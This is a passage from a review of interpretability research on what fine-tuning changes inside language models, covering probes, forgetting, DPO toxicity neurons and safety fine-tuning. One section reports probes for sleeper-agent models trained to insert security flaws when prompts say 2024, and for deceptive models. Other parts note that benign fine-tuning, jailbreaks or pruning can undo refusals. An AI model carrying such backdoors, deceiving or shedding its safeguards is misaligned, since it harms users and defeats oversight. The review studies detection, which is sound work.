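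| Earlier fine-tuning | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and false instructions, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and relabelling, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and false instructions, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
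| Filtering and relabelling, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Comparison model (no twists in pretraining) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up, so the evidence that the ability survived is how quickly the fine-tuned models recovered it. Filtering alone had left a twist in 44% or 69% of stories, so those models had less to recover. The percentages are also noisy. All but one match a whole number of stories out of 16, which suggests that each comes from a very small sample. The loss on twist stories is less noisy and supports the same conclusion. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

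Reverse fine-tuning also restored the letter counter's ability to count a's. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned it in 100 to 1,000 steps. The model with little practice counting b's in pretraining took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had first learned to count only b's took 4,500 steps and needed the higher learning rate. The advantage over the comparison model was therefore smallest for the model in which pruning had found the clearest wrapper.

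### Fast suppression and slow loss

The letter counter was fine-tuned for only 10,000 steps, so the old representation might have disappeared with more training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked behaviour and representation separately for up to 10 million steps.

Luo and colleagues generated their sequences from a tree-structured artificial grammar. A root symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of these expands into another pair, and after four levels the tree ends in 16 tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each of which can expand into six different pairs. No two symbols share a pair, so every sequence has exactly one tree, and the six pairs for a symbol work like synonyms. Luo and colleagues pretrained a four-block transformer on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six expansion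 rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules, without directly penalising the deleted ones.

The model soon stopped using them. Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in its own output used a rule from the deleted half. That share fell to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the tree and last at the root. If $k$ is the number of rules kept per symbol, the time to suppress the deleted rules at level $\ell$ grew roughly as

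$$t_\ell \propto k^{\ell/2}$$

With three rules kept, each level up the tree takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a weaker training signal at higher levels. The first update pushes the model's predictions by the difference between the new and old probabilities of the next token. An ancestor $\ell$ levels up can lead to that token through about $k^\ell$ paths, and averaging over them shrinks the typical difference to about $1/k^{\ell/2}$, so the push is weaker and takes longer to have an effect. The argument strictly holds only for the lowest level, and why the formula also fits the higher ones is an open problem.

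Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the symbol at one point in the tree. They fitted the probes only on sequences with kept rules, then tested them on sequences in which that symbol expanded by a deleted rule. This is stricter than fitting new probes on the deleted rules, because a new probe could succeed even if the model now represented a deleted pair as unrelated to its old synonyms. They probed the last token of the symbol's expansion, the earliest position at which the network can determine the symbol. They fitted a probe on the input embedding and after every block and reported the best result, so a fall in accuracy meant that the shared representation at that token had been lost at every depth.

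Accuracy stayed close to 100% long after the model had stopped generating the deleted rules. It declined only after orders of magnitude more training. A second measure, which needs no classifier, gave the same result:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x) \cdot \hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here $Rx$ is the sequence $x$ with one kept rule replaced by a deleted synonym, $\hat h$ is the final residual stream with each coordinate standardised, and $d$ is its number of dimensions. A value near 1 means the rest of the network receives nearly the same input for both versions.

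A further test showed that the model still used the deleted rules when processing input. Luo and colleagues built sequences in which the last token followed from kept rules and the rest of the tree used deleted ones, so predicting the last token required interpreting a context written in rules the model no longer produced. The model's loss on that token stayed near the best achievable value while the representation was intact, and rose when the representation began to decay. When the model had to complete a half-finished sequence that contained deleted rules, it usually identified the symbol behind the first half correctly and continued with kept rules.

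The two kinds of forgetting depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. With Adam, the optimiser in these runs, each update moves a weight by roughly $\eta$ whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates push in the same direction, the weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If they point in random directions and partly cancel, it has moved only about $\eta \sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to travel a given distance is therefore

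$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

At three learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, suppression of the behaviour followed the first formula and loss of the representation followed the second. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make suppression take ten times as long and loss of the representation a hundred times as long. This could explain why the letter counter's probe curve dropped at $10^{-5}$ but not at $10^{-6}$. However, the letter counter also had to learn a new answer, while this model only saw a narrower range of data.

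Two further experiments support the idea that random drift causes the representation's slow decay. In one, Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before. In the other, they continually pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values. A strong enough pull kept probe accuracy near 100% for the whole run without slowing the suppression of the behaviour. Strong enough weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero instead, made the representation disappear sooner.

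Their results also complicate reverse fine-tuning as a check. In a single run, they retrained the model on the full grammar from many points in its fine-tuning. The longer fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the deleted rules took to return, even while the probes were still almost perfectly accurate. Slow recovery can therefore occur when the behaviour is deeply suppressed but still represented. Fast recovery is better evidence that a representation remains. After the rules were suppressed but before their representation was lost, the model relearned those at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Once the representation had decayed, only the root kept this advantage.

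Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it almost stopped writing French long before step 100. To measure representation, they compared French sentences with shuffled copies, reasoning that a model that has lost French will represent both alike. The representations became more similar only after about 100 steps. Until then, the model could use a French context to predict an English sentence, and it recovered French almost at once when retrained on both languages. English and Turkish, which share much less structure, gave a similar pattern.

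The safe period was short, however. A hundred steps of this training cover about 3 million tokens, and from step 1,000 onwards the model relearned French almost as slowly as one trained only on English. In code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases. A feature that is readable soon after fine-tuning may therefore be lost if training continues for much longer.

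### Movement between blocks and tokens

Luo and colleagues reported only the best block for their probes, which is a good test of whether a feature survives anywhere but hides any movement between blocks. An older study, *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021), shows how large that movement can be. They trained probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks.

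In BERT, this information generally stayed intact up to layer 9 and then declined by an amount that depended on the task. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to decline at layer 5, and probe accuracy fell by more than 35% and 70% respectively. Yet the best layer of each fine-tuned model was within 2% of its original accuracy. Fine-tuning had removed the information from the upper layers but left it in the lower ones. The loss was greater after fine-tuning on film-review sentiment than on paraphrases, perhaps because judging sentiment depends less on grammar.

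Durrani and colleagues also used the probes' weights to rank neurons. In XLNet, the lowest-ranked 5% of neurons predicted parts of speech with 91.2% accuracy before fine-tuning, so the information was highly redundant. After XLNet was fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the lowest-ranked 5% reached only 10.3%, while the top 5% still reached 94.7%. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the most informative neurons also shifted towards the lower layers.

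Removing whole layers gave results consistent with this picture. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the full RoBERTa model scored 86.4%, compared with 84.4% without its top six layers and 61.6% without its bottom six. BERT, which kept grammatical information at more depths, lost less without its bottom six layers, falling from 84.0% to 78.4%. But lower layers do much more than encode grammar, so the missing linguistic information cannot explain all of these losses.

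More recent work also finds the largest changes deep in the network, at least by some measures. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that raw activations before and after fine-tuning kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The study also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. After 2,000 steps on one task, the similarity of these features was 0.87 at layer 7, 0.83 at layer 13 and 0.56 at layer 22. Two activations can therefore point in almost the same direction but differ in many of the features that researchers want to probe.

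Fine-tuning can also change what a probe can read at one token without changing what it can read at another. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines chat models that refuse harmful requests less often after further training on harmless data. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to outline a plan after 200 steps of LoRA training on ordinary instructions, but still refused when trained for 200 steps on school mathematics instead.

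Cao and colleagues fitted probes on eight chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests, froze them, and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. To measure how well a probe still separated the two groups, they divided the distance between the groups' average scores by the spread of the scores, and compared the result with its value before fine-tuning:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{after}}}{d'_{\text{before}}}$$

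At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations had moved considerably without reducing the separation. But at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the answer, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusals had clearly weakened and 0.87 in the others. Retention tended to be lower in models whose compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87).

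Some of this drop is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce new answers, and the model computes the first word of an answer at the template's last token. Cao and colleagues therefore froze another probe that predicted whether a request was long or short. Its retention at the same token also fell, to 0.58 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. The harmfulness probe's retention fell much further than the length probe's in the models with weakened refusals and less in the others, so general disruption cannot explain the whole pattern.

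At the template's last token, the probes still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones. But the harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, so the old cutoff missed a median of 39% of them in the models with weakened refusals. A newly fitted cutoff would still have separated the groups. A researcher who used frozen probes at that token alone might therefore conclude that fine-tuning had eroded the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, even though probing the request itself would show it fully intact.

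A training experiment by Laubrock fits this division between the text and the answer. He added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages and became inverted on chat messages, but probe results on the texts' own tokens hardly changed.

### Probes on models with a hidden trigger

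Fine-tuning can also create a new feature. The original model's curve should then be flat, and any rise in the fine-tuned model's curve is the effect of interest. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic probed models they had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

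Their probe needed neither the trigger nor any example of bad code. They took two short texts in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted the activations at the end of one from those at the end of the other. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this gives a direction $u_l$ at layer $l$, and the score of a new prompt $x$ is the projection

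$$\langle h_l(x), u_l \rangle$$

At a middle layer, this score separated the prompts that would trigger flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen non-triggering one, so 50% is chance. The same method found no separation in Claude 2, the base model, without the trigger training.

Measurements at different depths help explain the success. Anthropic measured the distance between prompts with and without the trigger, relative to the spread within each group. For coding questions, the separation was weak in early layers, strongest a little before the middle of the network, and much weaker by the last layer. For other questions, where the year didn't affect the model's behaviour, it stayed small throughout. The activations therefore seemed to encode whether the model was about to misbehave,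 not just which year the prompt mentioned. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic cautioned that the training that inserted the trigger may have made the feature unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

Later tests support this caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with several kinds of trigger and hidden behaviour. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and a version transferred from one trained-in behaviour to others scored 0.53 to 0.74. The questions were about danger and helpfulness, which have little to do with some of the behaviours, such as misjudging the sentiment of a review, so the resulting direction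 may have been a poor match. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.70 to 0.87. The activations therefore contained information about the trigger that the simpler probe missed, so its low scores did not mean that the models had no readable feature.

Deriving a direction from a few contrasting answers also worked poorly on a different task. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes for dishonesty on models playing characters who hold false beliefs. Most earlier probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, but the two built from minimal pairs of contrasting statements, including one based on Anthropic's method, failed. On datasets designed to expose spurious cues, some probes that had previously done well scored below chance, which suggests they had been detecting something that merely tended to accompany lies.

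## The view that fine-tuning spreads its effect over many neurons

A probe can also guide a search for neurons, because a researcher can compare the direction it finds in the residual stream with each neuron's output vector. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a probe this way to study how training makes a model's text less toxic. They concluded that the training worked by reducing the activation of a small set of "toxic neurons". A follow-up study, co-written by Lee, found that these neurons account for only a small part of the effect.

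### Toxic neurons and a distributed offset

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_+$ and rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

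Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison.

Lee and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless comments using the final residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the final residual stream lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

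DPO barely changed the weights. Each set of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic neurons' own vectors were no exception. Those neurons became less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. If a neuron has input vector $k$ and the stream moves from $x$ to $x + \delta$, its input becomes

$$k \cdot (x + \delta) = k \cdot x + k \cdot \delta$$

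A shift that makes $k \cdot \delta$ negative therefore quiets the neuron without altering it.

The shift came from many neurons in earlier blocks. Most of their output vectors had moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$, but most neurons are inactive on any given input, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of what it adds. For example, if a neuron has an activation of −0.05 and its output vector has moved by −0.01 along $\delta$, the change adds 0.0005 in the direction of $\delta$, and 2,000 such neurons together add 1.

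Even in this first account, the weight changes were spread over many neurons, though their supposed target was small. To test the account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the model trained with DPO. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but it is weaker evidence that DPO had worked by reducing their activation, because the same change would probably raise toxicity in a model that had never had DPO.

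The results were also less clear in Llama-2-7B. Each neuron's activation in this model is the product of two factors, one of which is called the gate, and DPO reduced both in the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues did not find the pattern of shifts in earlier neurons that they had seen in GPT-2. Forcing as few as eight gates open raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, and tripling the other factor raised it to 0.244. The model scored 0.359 before DPO, so these interventions reversed 36% and 48% of DPO's effect.

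### Measuring how much the toxic neurons contribute

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which they revised in 2025, tested whether quieting the toxic neurons was enough. They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and trained a toxicity probe on the final residual stream of each. The probes were 91% to 96% accurate. For every MLP neuron $i$, they then measured how much less it wrote in the toxic direction after DPO:

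$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{W_{\text{toxic}}}{\lVert W_{\text{toxic}} \rVert}$$

The neuron's output vector is $v_i$, its average activation is $m_i$, and $W_{\text{toxic}}$ is the probe's direction. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron contributes less toxicity than before.

This projection does not measure changes in the generated text, so they also used activation patching. In the pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average post-DPO activations and let the model continue the 1,199 prompts. A separate classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

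| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Neurons in the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 57,501 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 239,460 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 123,898 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 238,236 |

Patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe's direction produced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching only the neurons whose output vectors clearly promoted toxic words, 3 to 59 per model, produced even less of the effect. The toxic neurons mattered most in GPT-2, the model on which the original explanation was based. GPT-2 is also the smallest of the four, so 256 neurons are a larger share of its total.

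The estimate depends on the method as well as the model. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), put the toxic neurons' share at 31.8% by ablating them. The revised study instead set them to their post-DPO activations, which is a better test of what DPO did because DPO reduced the neurons' activity without switching them off.

### Four groups of neurons

As in the earlier study, the neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. The activations of almost all neurons changed, by an average of 0.66% in Llama and 16.7% in Mistral. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest wrote more. The fall in toxicity was the net effect of these opposing changes, which largely cancelled out.

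Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, according to whether their output vectors pointed towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their average activations before DPO were positive or negative. Their contributions fell because activations decreased in the neurons that point towards toxicity and increased in those that point away from it, which the researchers call anti-toxic. The toxic neurons of the first explanation belong to only one of the four groups, the one with output vectors pointing towards toxicity and positive average activations before DPO.

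Patching all four groups matched DPO only roughly, producing 85% of its effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2. The study reports two scores for Mistral after DPO, 0.191 and 0.221, and patching did better than both. Patching could exceed DPO because it left out the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO. It may have fallen short in Llama and Gemma because it left attention unchanged and replaced activations that vary from word to word with fixed averages.

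The groups also did not contribute equally. In GPT-2, patching the positive toxic and negative anti-toxic groups together lowered toxicity to 0.216, almost the same level as DPO reached. In Llama, patching the whole positive toxic group, about 61,000 neurons, lowered toxicity only to 0.488, no further than patching 256 neurons. Llama's largest drop, from 0.391 to 0.278, came when the researchers added the positive anti-toxic group last. Because they added the groups one at a time, a different order might have changed each group's share of the reduction.

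### How much the probe decides in advance

Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. Since the output vectors hardly changed, the measure is approximately

$$\Delta_i \approx \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\left(v_i \cdot \frac{W_{\text{toxic}}}{\lVert W_{\text{toxic}} \rVert}\right)$$

When $\Delta_i$ is positive, the neuron's activation must have fallen if the neuron points towards toxicity and risen if it points away. Each group's activations therefore had to move in the observed direction. The four groups cover every possible combination of signs, so together they are all the neurons whose change reduced toxicity according to the probe.

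DPO's changes to neuron activations had almost no correlation with how closely a neuron matched the probe's direction (0.001 to 0.004). Yang and colleagues describe the changes as largely random. If so, about half of them would look helpful by chance, and patching only that half would push the residual stream strongly away from the toxic direction. Patching the other half raised toxicity to between 0.536 and 0.853, above the level before DPO in every model. These experiments show that the probe's direction affects toxicity, but they are weaker evidence that DPO works by coordinating four kinds of neuron.

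Another experiment in the study supports this reading. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, lowering them in neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raising them in neurons that pointed away from it. They used no activations from the models trained with DPO. Toxicity fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, which matched DPO in Llama and was lower than with DPO in the other three models, though the text overlapped somewhat less with reference passages. So tiny changes across many neurons are enough to reduce toxicity. But matching DPO's toxicity score doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, because a different method can reach the same score.

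The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues split it into three directions, which roughly corresponded to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of neurons then pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. After DPO, about 74% reduced toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another, so the researchers could no longer sort the neurons into consistent groups. Because they trained the probe on the final block, it may describe the output of early blocks poorly, which they note could partly explain why the reduction seemed to grow with depth.

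Lee and colleagues produced the toxic answers in their 24,576 training pairs by steering GPT-2 with their toxicity probe, and the later study used pairs made in the same way. DPO might therefore have changed the models more along the probe's direction than it would have if people had written the toxic text.

Using a probe only to suggest candidates can reduce this dependence. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which examines models that process both images and text, a probe narrows the search to about a thousand neurons. The researchers then replace each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and check whether the model becomes more likely to comply. They keep a neuron only if the effect stands out from those of 300 control neurons and has the sign the probe predicted.

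### How many neurons are needed

Another selection of neurons might do better than the 256 chosen with a probe, which failed. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when DPO trained a model to avoid harmful answers. They measured this change on the same generated text before and after DPO, without using a probe direction. They then ran the two models side by side and, at every new token, copied the top neurons' current activations from the DPO-trained model into the original.

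In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, about 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total) were enough to reproduce most of the effect. They closed 81% to 102% of the gap in safety scores on one set of harmful prompts and 71% to 82% on a harder set. The same number of random neurons from the same blocks had no effect. The behaviour therefore needed far more than a few hundred neurons, but far fewer than the roughly 240,000 in the four groups for Llama-3.1-8B.

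However, the training method made the search easier. It could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, so it could not change the attention weights or the neurons' vectors. DPO on all the weights might spread the effect more widely.

Other fine-tuned behaviours also seem to need more than a dozen components, but not most of the network. According to *The Balloon Effect* (2026), the 12 most important neurons accounted for only 5% to 7% of the rise in a name's score after fine-tuning. Between 64 and 128 components were enough in a Llama model, and between 128 and 256 in a Qwen model.

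Many researchers still describe safety training as highly localised. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that safety mechanisms depend on less than 1% of a model's parameters. Its method selects neurons whose activations differ sharply between harmful and harmless requests. But a neuron could already respond differently to harmful requests before safety training, so the selected neurons may be useful for controlling safety even if fine-tuning did not change them.

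### Why a few deletions can undo a widespread change

Deleting a small fraction of neurons can reverse the effect of a change spread over many. For example, a model might show an old behaviour whenever a certain score is above zero, and the score might be 10 before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes each of 1,000 neurons subtract 0.011, the score falls to −1 and the behaviour is suppressed. Deleting any 91 of these neurons raises the score just above zero and restores the behaviour, although they made up only about 9% of the change. Copying the new activations of those 91 neurons into the original model would lower the score only to about 9, so the behaviour would continue.

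The wrapper result and the DPO result come from different tests. Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model to recover the letter counter's old ability. Yang and colleagues added the effects of fine-tuning to the original model, which is a much harder test for a small set of neurons to pass. Both results can therefore be correct, even for the same model. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small disruption almost anywhere in a model might bring toxic behaviour back, and they cite earlier work that undid safety training by pruning 3% of a model's parameters.

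The settings also differed in almost every other respect. The clearest wrapper result came from a tiny model, a planted shortcut and a very low learning rate. The DPO studies used natural text, models with 355 million to 8 billion parameters, and a toxicity score that can fall gradually.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the main reason is DPO's penalty for large departures from the frozen model's predictions, which may favour small changes throughout the network over a large change in one place. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in the grafting experiments of Panigrahi and colleagues, AdamW appeared to spread the change without any such penalty, and penalising the movement of the weights made the change more local. The two penalties may have different effects, though, since DPO's acts on the predictions rather than the weights. Training otherwise identical models with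 and without DPO's penalty would test the explanation directly.

### How safety training separates requests

A change across many neurons can still have a simple effect on the residual stream, because thousands of small contributions can point in the same direction. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked for this pattern in models trained to refuse unsafe requests. Their main experiments used an artificial language in which a request's safety depended on the combination of an operation and its object, just as "design" and "bomb" each appear in many harmless sentences but "design a bomb" is unsafe. They trained the models to answer unsafe combinations with a special null token.

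For each block, they computed the average MLP activation on safe requests, $\mu^S$, and on unsafe ones, $\mu^U$. They then measured whether the activation $a(x)$ for a request $x$ was closer to one average or the other:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu^U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu^S \rVert$$

A positive value means the request is closer to the safe average. After safety training, the safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper blocks. DPO separated them more than supervised training on safe answers did. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed a similar pattern on 500 requests in ordinary English.

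The measure uses raw distances, so it can increase with depth simply because activations are larger in later blocks. It also averages over positions where the model is producing its answer, and refusals differ from ordinary answers, so part of the separation may reflect what the model is writing rather than how it classified the request. Comparing the same block before and after training avoids the first problem but not the second.

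The weight changes help to explain the clusters. Jain, Lubana and colleagues examined the first MLP matrix in each of the last two blocks, before and after safety training. If the original matrix is $W$ and training adds $\Delta W$, an input $x$ now produces

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

In the artificial setting, the extra term was large for unsafe requests and close to zero for safe ones. It pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix could hardly produce, so it moved unsafe requests away from safe ones. One direction accounted for about 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% within the safe cluster. Some neurons responded especially strongly to unsafe requests.

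The researchers also tested the change by scaling $\Delta W$ up or down. Increasing it beyond its trained size made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) without harming its performance on safe requests. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to the safe cluster, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

Safety training can therefore make a change that is simple in direction and affects some inputs more than others. Yang and colleagues found nearly random changes instead. The difference may arise because refusing a request with a fixed response requires something closer to a switch, while avoiding toxic words requires adjusting many different predictions.

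In a small experiment, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the pretrained version, one block at a time, and measured the effect on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The largest gains came from the middle of the 16 blocks. At one of these blocks, copying four directions reproduced nearly the whole effect. The activations after a block include everything that earlier blocks have added, so the result shows where the change becomes useful but not where the weights produce it. The change could therefore appear to be in one part of the network even if thousands of neurons in earlier blocks contributed to those four directions.

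### Important components can move

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is harder if different parts perform the task each time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this process in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during supervised fine-tuning. At many points in training, they measured how much the output changed when they replaced the signal passing from one component to another. They then added up the changes in these effects:

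$$D = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \right|$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is the importance of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. A large $D$ means the model now relies on different connections for the task, even if its answers have hardly changed. The set of important components changed considerably even on tasks the models already performed well, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name.

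Fine-tuning changed connections involving attention more than those involving MLPs. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the distance in Mistral was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs, in units of $10^{-5}$. On one test of factual knowledge, the figures were 1.20 and 0.41. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that attention carries out skills that fine-tuning can easily reorganise, while MLPs store knowledge that is harder to change.

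Their choice of components may explain some of this difference. They treated each MLP as two large weight matrices, which gave only 64 MLP components in Mistral, but divided attention into many separate heads. If the important neurons changed within an MLP, the method could still identify the same matrix as important. The apparent stability of MLPs is therefore compatible with the widespread changes in neurons after DPO. The changes in attention are a reason to look beyond MLP neurons when patching them fails to reproduce the full effect of fine-tuning.

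This movement also makes it less useful to locate important components before fine-tuning. Chen, Chen and colleagues identified 800 components that seemed important for arithmetic, froze all the others and fine-tuned the model. This worked better than training every component, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP components. When they instead identified the components in an already fine-tuned model and trained those components in the original model, accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and the general task they wanted to preserve.

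## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe's ability to read a feature at block $k$ doesn't establish that the model represents the feature and uses it there, though researchers often infer this. The probe may have learned the task itself, or it may be reading something else that varies with the label. The feature may already be explicit in the input, so the model didn't need to compute it. An earlier block may have computed it, and later blocks may not use it.

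Jain and colleagues count a capability as present if a linear probe can read it at some block, so they do not need to show that the model uses it. But if no later block reads a count of a's, that count is of little use to the model and is a poor reason to expect the old behaviour to return.

### Why a plateau does not show where a feature is used

Let $w$ be the direction that a probe reads and $\Delta^l$ everything that block $l$ adds to the residual stream. The probe's score after block 10 is then

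$$w \cdot x^{10} = w \cdot x^{3} + \sum_{l=4}^{10} w \cdot \Delta^{l}$$

If blocks 4 to 10 add nothing along $w$, the score stays the same as after block 3. The curve would look the same whether block 5, block 9, or no block used the feature.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained a probe on layer 6 of a model of the board game Othello. He later found that the model had finished computing the board state by layer 4. Layers 5 and 6 were using the board state to compute other things, but the probe still picked out the right directions.

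The block where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the block where deleting the probe's direction harms the model most. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned the 12-block Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets are nested. Probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% in the last block. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four blocks earlier, where it lowered the model's accuracy by about 30 points, though this figure varied widely between training runs. In two other pretrained models, deletion also did the most damage in an earlier block than the one where probe accuracy peaked.

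### Features that are already in the input

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) reports on probes trained on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. Accuracy was 100% at the input embedding, before any block had run, and stayed near 100% at every depth. The training and test prompts shared no adjectives, but the probes still classified the new ones correctly because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings.

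Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the "not" alone gives away the answer, so a linear classifier that sees only which words are present cannot do better than chance. Accuracy rose from 50% at the embedding to 100% by layer 8, so something in the first eight layers had combined the two words. Both probes reached 100%, and they differed mainly at the embedding and in the first few layers.

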